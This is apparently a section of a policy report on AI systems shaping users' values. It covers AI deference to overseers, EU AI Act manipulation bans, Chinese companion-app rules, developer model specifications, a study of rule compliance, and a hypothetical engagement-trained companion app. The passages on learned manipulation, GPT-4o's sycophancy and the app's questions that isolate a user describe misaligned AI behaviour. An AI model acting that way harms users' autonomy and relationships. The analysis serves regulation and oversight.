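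There is a strong case for an AI system to follow its overseers' instructions even when it judges that their values are wrong, provided that institutions make the overseers likely to hear from people who disagree with them. A system that departed from its instructions in the 1950s might have helped patients. But overseers who disagree with a system usually cannot tell whether it has understood something they missed or has made a mistake. If it can overrule them, they also lose the power to correct it when it is wrong.

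A right to contest decisions can help. A patient who discovered that her doctors had lied to her could object by a standard that neither they nor the assistant had taught her. Complaints like hers can expose a value that everyone in charge shares, which the hospital's reviewers could not do alone. But complaints are not fully independent of the assistant, since fewer patients would have complained if it had also told them for years that doctors know best.

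### Do autonomy and oversight support each other?

One can argue that human oversight and personal autonomy require each other. An overseer without values of her own can only repeat the system's verdict, and people who cannot correct the systems that influence them have less authority over their lives. This argument is convincing if overseeing AI is part of how people govern themselves. It also gives developers a reason to protect people's ability to disagree with their products. But people usually govern such systems as a group. If most of a hospital's staff vote for an assistant that comments on their friendships at work, a pharmacist who finds it intrusive has taken part in oversight but still cannot control what it says to her.

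The opposing view is that oversight gives some people power over what others may see and hear, so more of it means less autonomy for everyone else. This view applies best to oversight used as a safety check, where an overseer can act without consulting the user. Even then, oversight and autonomy often don't conflict, since almost any patient would want someone to stop an assistant from recommending a fatal dose. They conflict when people disagree about what counts as harm, as they often do about values. Under Article 14, overseers must also guard against risks to fundamental rights, so they may have to weigh a user's freedom of thought against the harm they want to prevent.

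A right to contest decisions supports the autonomy of the people who use it, because it limits what overseers can do to them without giving reasons. But it can also reduce other people's autonomy. Suppose a father complains that an assistant discussed leaving the family's religion with his adult daughter, and the company removes the subject for everyone. His complaint has then restricted thousands of people who took no part in it, including his daughter. He is entitled to object to what the assistant says to him, but she should decide what it may discuss with her.

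## What do laws and developers' rules forbid?

The EU's AI Act bans manipulation only if it distorts people's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm, so an AI system could slowly change what a user values without breaking the law. Developers promise more in their own rules, but users cannot enforce those promises. The main published test of whether models follow these rules covered single answers, not months of conversation.

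### The EU's bans on manipulation and exploitation

Two clauses of the AI Act are relevant to value-shaping. Article 5(1)(a) covers the manipulation of any person, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. A practice violates a clause only if it meets all four of that clause's conditions.

| Condition | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system | The same |
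| Method | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Behaviour | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide as they otherwise would not have | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially |
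| Harm | This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | The same |

A system can meet the condition on method even if no human intended it to manipulate anyone. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, say that a technique can be purposefully manipulative if, for example, the system learned during RLHF that manipulation earns approval. That would cover the manipulative models that Williams and Carroll trained on simulated feedback. But the Commission exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. The distinction between learned and incidental manipulation is unclear, and the assistant that turned Hugh, the tax lawyer, towards his family could be classed as either. Training rewarded it for mentioning his daughters, but only because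 users liked talking about the people they love.

The condition on behaviour is harder to meet. The European Commission describes subliminal techniques as ones whose effects a person may not notice, including effects on how she forms values and opinions. It also counts interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as a possible impairment. A regulator could cite these passages against a system that covertly altered someone's values, but the person must still have made a decision she would not otherwise have made, and her ability to make an informed decision must have been appreciably weaker. The Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may be affecting one's behaviour. Hugh knew what a partnership offered and what his family would lose, so a regulator would have to base its case on his not knowing that the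 assistant regularly brought up his daughters.

The ban also requires significant harm. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and judges significance by factors such as severity, scale, duration and reversibility. Psychological harm can build up unnoticed, so influence is not exempt merely because it is gradual. But the list does not include loss of autonomy, although the Commission gives protecting autonomy as a main reason for the ban. If a change in someone's values does not leave them ill, injured or poorer, it probably does not count as the required kind of harm.

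The European Commission places outside the ban a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. If legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, though, the good result cannot excuse hidden influence on smokers who never agreed to it. The Commission does give weight to consent in another example, where it accepts subliminal techniques in a language course because users know about them and freely choose the course.

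Article 5(1)(b) protects children better, because a regulator does not have to show that the system impaired their ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission warns that practices which keep children dependent on a service can shape their values and beliefs, and gives the example of a system that imitates human emotion and fosters an unhealthy attachment. The clause protects adults less. It does not count loneliness as a vulnerability, because anyone can be lonely, but a regulator could still act under Article 5(1)(a) against a system that exploited loneliness.

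There is a good argument for keeping the harm threshold. Companies that break these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the European Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly. Without a threshold, officials might also have to decide which changes in people's values are bad, though a ban limited to hidden techniques would avoid that problem.

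The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but regulators have used them little so far, if at all. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the bans, says the enforcement rules apply from 2 August 2026. In the consultation for that review, most of the member states present saw no need to change the list of banned practices. digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report* (2026), a Portuguese government summary, adds that there were no reported breaches and that the Commission will monitor self-help and emotional-support chatbots. The lack of reported breaches means little, because enforcement had not begun. The Commission's guidelines are also not binding, as the German regulator's page, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, states, so a court could interpret the clauses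 differently.

According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), legislators have since added two bans to Article 5 that apply from 2 December 2026. The bans cover sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, not influence on values.

### The European convention and China's rules

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on artificial intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, has a wider aim than the AI Act. Article 7 requires states to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy in relation to AI systems, and Article 5 calls on them to protect people's ability to form opinions freely. Neither duty depends on distorted behaviour or significant harm. But the convention binds only states that ratify it, and leaves them considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies. It could lead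 a government to ban hidden influence on values, but it sets no fines for companies that practise it.

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, directly address companion apps. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published for comment in December 2025 prohibited providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or induce dependence. It also prohibited emotional manipulation that damages users' dignity or mental health, and required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A regulator enforcing the draft's ban on those design goals would not first have to show that a user had come to serious harm.

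The same draft told providers to use training data consistent with "core socialist values". It limited how companies could influence users while promoting values chosen by the state. Someone who objects to domination would welcome the limits on companies but worry about the state's influence.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers also write documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them to guide training. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since May 2024. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) includes the Swiss AI Charter, which guides an open model developed by ETH Zurich, EPFL and other Swiss institutions. None of the three documents has the force of law.

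| Subject | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | Swiss AI Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Protect users' independent thinking and their right to reach their own conclusions | Help users without pursuing an agenda of its own | Support independent judgment, respect individual and collective agency, and avoid paternalism |
| Persuasion | Use evidence, sound argument and only those appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant | Do not steer users by manipulation, concealment or selective emphasis | Separate facts from advocacy and do not manipulate democratic debate |
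| Moral advice | Avoid unrequested moralising, and by default keep opinions on divisive political issues private | Present contested questions fairly and do not preach | Admit conflicts between values, and do not take sides too soon |
| Dependence | Accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection | Support users' ties to other people | Prevent unhealthy dependence and support independent decisions |

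All three would forbid an assistant to frighten Ana into taking the job. They differ more over influence that is neither false nor deliberate. Anthropic treats selective emphasis as deception when it creates a false impression, while OpenAI treats it as steering when it serves an agenda of the assistant's own. Hugh's assistant gave him no false impression of his daughters, and arguably had no agenda, so its one-sided questions might slip past both rules. (An earlier Model Spec told the assistant not to try to change anyone's mind. That was simpler, but hard to reconcile with correcting a user's mistakes.)

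The documents also differ on when a model may raise a moral question that the user didn't ask. Suppose Ana mentions that she is moving and that her partner cannot, but asks only for help with a resignation letter. The Swiss charter tells the model to recognise conflicts between values openly, which gives it a reason to point out that moving may harm the relationship. But the charter also tells the model not to overreach, and doesn't explain which instruction takes priority. Anthropic's warning against unrequested moralising and OpenAI's approach both favour just writing the letter. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined a version of OpenAI's Model Spec in which even a refusal should usually take one sentence and never be preachy. That version also tells the assistant to try to prevent harm in an emergency without being judgmental.

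A developer can promote values even while asking its model to be neutral. Under the charter printed by Hernández-Cano and colleagues, the model should seek consensus, favour local and decentralised solutions, and encourage careful steps over abrupt change. These are reasonable ideals with a long history in Swiss politics, but a campaigner who thinks her country needs abrupt change would not find them neutral. If many people planned their campaigns with such a model, it could make them more cautious without recommending a party.

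Anthropic's test for dependence relies on the user's endorsement, which Claude may have influenced. In its constitution, Anthropic partly makes up for this by asking Claude to show, when it gives emotional support, that it cares about the person having other sources of support. In October 2025, OpenAI added a Model Spec section on respecting real-world ties, which discourages language that might isolate users. This rule depends less on what the user has come to want, so it better protects users against changes the assistant caused, but it may frustrate someone who has chosen solitude for good reasons.

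Anthropic does not let the companies that build products on Claude instruct it to manipulate users against their interests. OpenAI likewise placed its section on real-world ties among the rules that other companies cannot override. The Swiss developers cannot keep such control, because they have released the model for anyone to modify. Hernández-Cano and colleagues recommend standing instructions that summarise the charter, but whoever runs the model can delete them.

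### Do models follow these rules?

Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against rules published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to find out whether models do what their developers promise. For each rule, GPT-4.1 generated test prompts, and the researchers selected 20. Another model then judged whether each answer complied. In the main comparison, each developer's own model judged the answers, on the principle that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules by its own assessment.

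| Developer | Rules | Prompts | Share of answers judged compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google | 23 | 460 | 64.0% |

Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts to produce both compliant and non-compliant answers, so these scores do not mean that Claude breaks its rules in nearly a fifth of ordinary conversations. The scores also do not rank the developers cleanly, because each had to meet different rules. Google's rules came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, a research chatbot, and may not describe what Google wanted from the later Gemini models in the test.

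A model that judges its own answers may overlook their faults, so Ahmed and colleagues averaged the verdicts of three judge models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The scores changed little, but judges can make the same mistake. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm required the assistant to admit its lack of training and offer only generic advice, and the judges gave failing marks to models that explained how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges applied the rule too literally and missed its purpose.

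GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation than overall. This result is the most relevant to value-shaping, but it is imprecise. With 20 prompts for a rule and a true compliance rate of 80 per cent, the standard error is about 9 percentage points.

Published rules also do not prevent training from rewarding behavior that breaks them. Ahmed and colleagues recount that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the company's own rules, and that OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted different feedback signals. One would expect this kind of failure if people reward flattery.

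The study tested older models against older rules, so it cannot show how well today's models follow the 2026 constitution or the later versions of the Model Spec. It also left multi-turn conversations to future research, and slow influence would be hard to detect without them. Suppose one model casts doubt on a user's friends in 3 per cent of its replies about them, and another does so in 6 per cent. In 20 replies, one would expect 0.6 such remarks from the first model and 1.2 from the second, a difference too small to notice. A user who received 50 replies a week about friends would read about 78 such remarks in a year from the first model and 156 from the second.

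### A companion app

Suppose Jonas, who is 34, talks to a companion app called Marlow most evenings. Its developer trained it to keep conversations going, and it learned that they last longer if it asks whether his friends really listened to him. It never lies or tells him to stay at home. After a year, he values Marlow's company above his friendships and has let most of them lapse. He is content, sleeps well, goes to work and pays €15 a month.

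Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of Article 5 may complain to the national authority that enforces it. The authority would have to connect Marlow's questions to an impaired decision and to significant harm. According to the European Commission's examples, the ban may cover a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. It doesn't cover one that uses a human-like manner to be more engaging, if serious harm, unhealthy attachment and dependency are all unlikely. Jonas's case falls between these examples because he is attached to Marlow but shows no sign of illness.

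The authority could argue that years of isolation are reasonably likely to damage Jonas's mental health. The company would reply that he is well, that nobody designed the questions to isolate him, and that people in their thirties often lose touch with friends. The company's own trials might help to settle whether the questions cause isolation. Suppose that 30 per cent of users let friendships lapse when Marlow asked these questions, compared with 20 per cent of similar users when it did not. If the questions never saved a friendship, they caused a third of the lapses in the first group, though nobody could tell whether Jonas's were among them. The authority might not need to know, because the European Commission allows it to consider the likely effect on an average member of the group, but it would still have to prove the harm.

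If Jonas were 15, the authority could use Article 5(1)(b) without having to show that he was less able to make an informed decision. EU consumer law does not require significant harm, so it may apply more easily to the adult Jonas. A consumer authority would have to show that Marlow's conduct was unfair and likely to affect an average consumer's decision about a transaction, such as whether to renew the subscription. But a ruling about the subscription would not address Jonas's friendships.

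| Rule | Who could act | What they would have to show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | National authority | A manipulative technique, an impaired decision and likely significant harm | Lost friendships without serious harm |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | National authority | Exploitation of age, disability or social or economic situation, and likely significant harm | An adult who is merely lonely |
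| EU consumer law | Consumer authority | An unfair practice likely to affect a transaction | Changes in values that affect no transaction |
| Council of Europe convention | A state that has ratified it | Whatever its own law requires | Companies that no national law covers |
| China's rules, in their draft wording | Chinese regulators | That the company aimed to replace social contact or create dependence | Dependence that nobody planned |
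| Model developer's document | The developer | That the app makes the model break its rules | Apps built on an open model |

Chinese regulators could easily check whether Marlow reminds users to take a break after two hours, but Jonas would never see the reminder if he talked for ninety minutes a night. It would be harder to prove that the company had a forbidden design goal, because it aimed only for longer conversations. If Marlow ran on Claude or an OpenAI model, the model's developer could demand changes or withdraw access, but only if it noticed a pattern that isn't visible in any single conversation. If Marlow ran on Apertus, the Swiss developers could do neither.

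Evidence would be hard to get under any of these rules. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report made with a European consumer federation, tested three companion products and found that Article 5 is of limited use against them, partly because it is unclear which of their practices count as manipulative. EPC's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* points out that much of the harm occurs in private conversations and affects users unevenly. It adds that a clinical study of such harm would legally make the chatbot a medical device, which discourages the research regulators need.

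EPC proposes that the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act impose a duty of care on AI systems in emotionally sensitive settings and restrict advertising in products that people use for emotional support. Marlow carries no advertising, so only the duty of care would help Jonas. It would help most if it required the company to test, before release and again after months of use, whether talking to Marlow leads people to see their friends less. Without such a test, an authority might learn of the problem only from a complaint, and Jonas doesn't want to make one.
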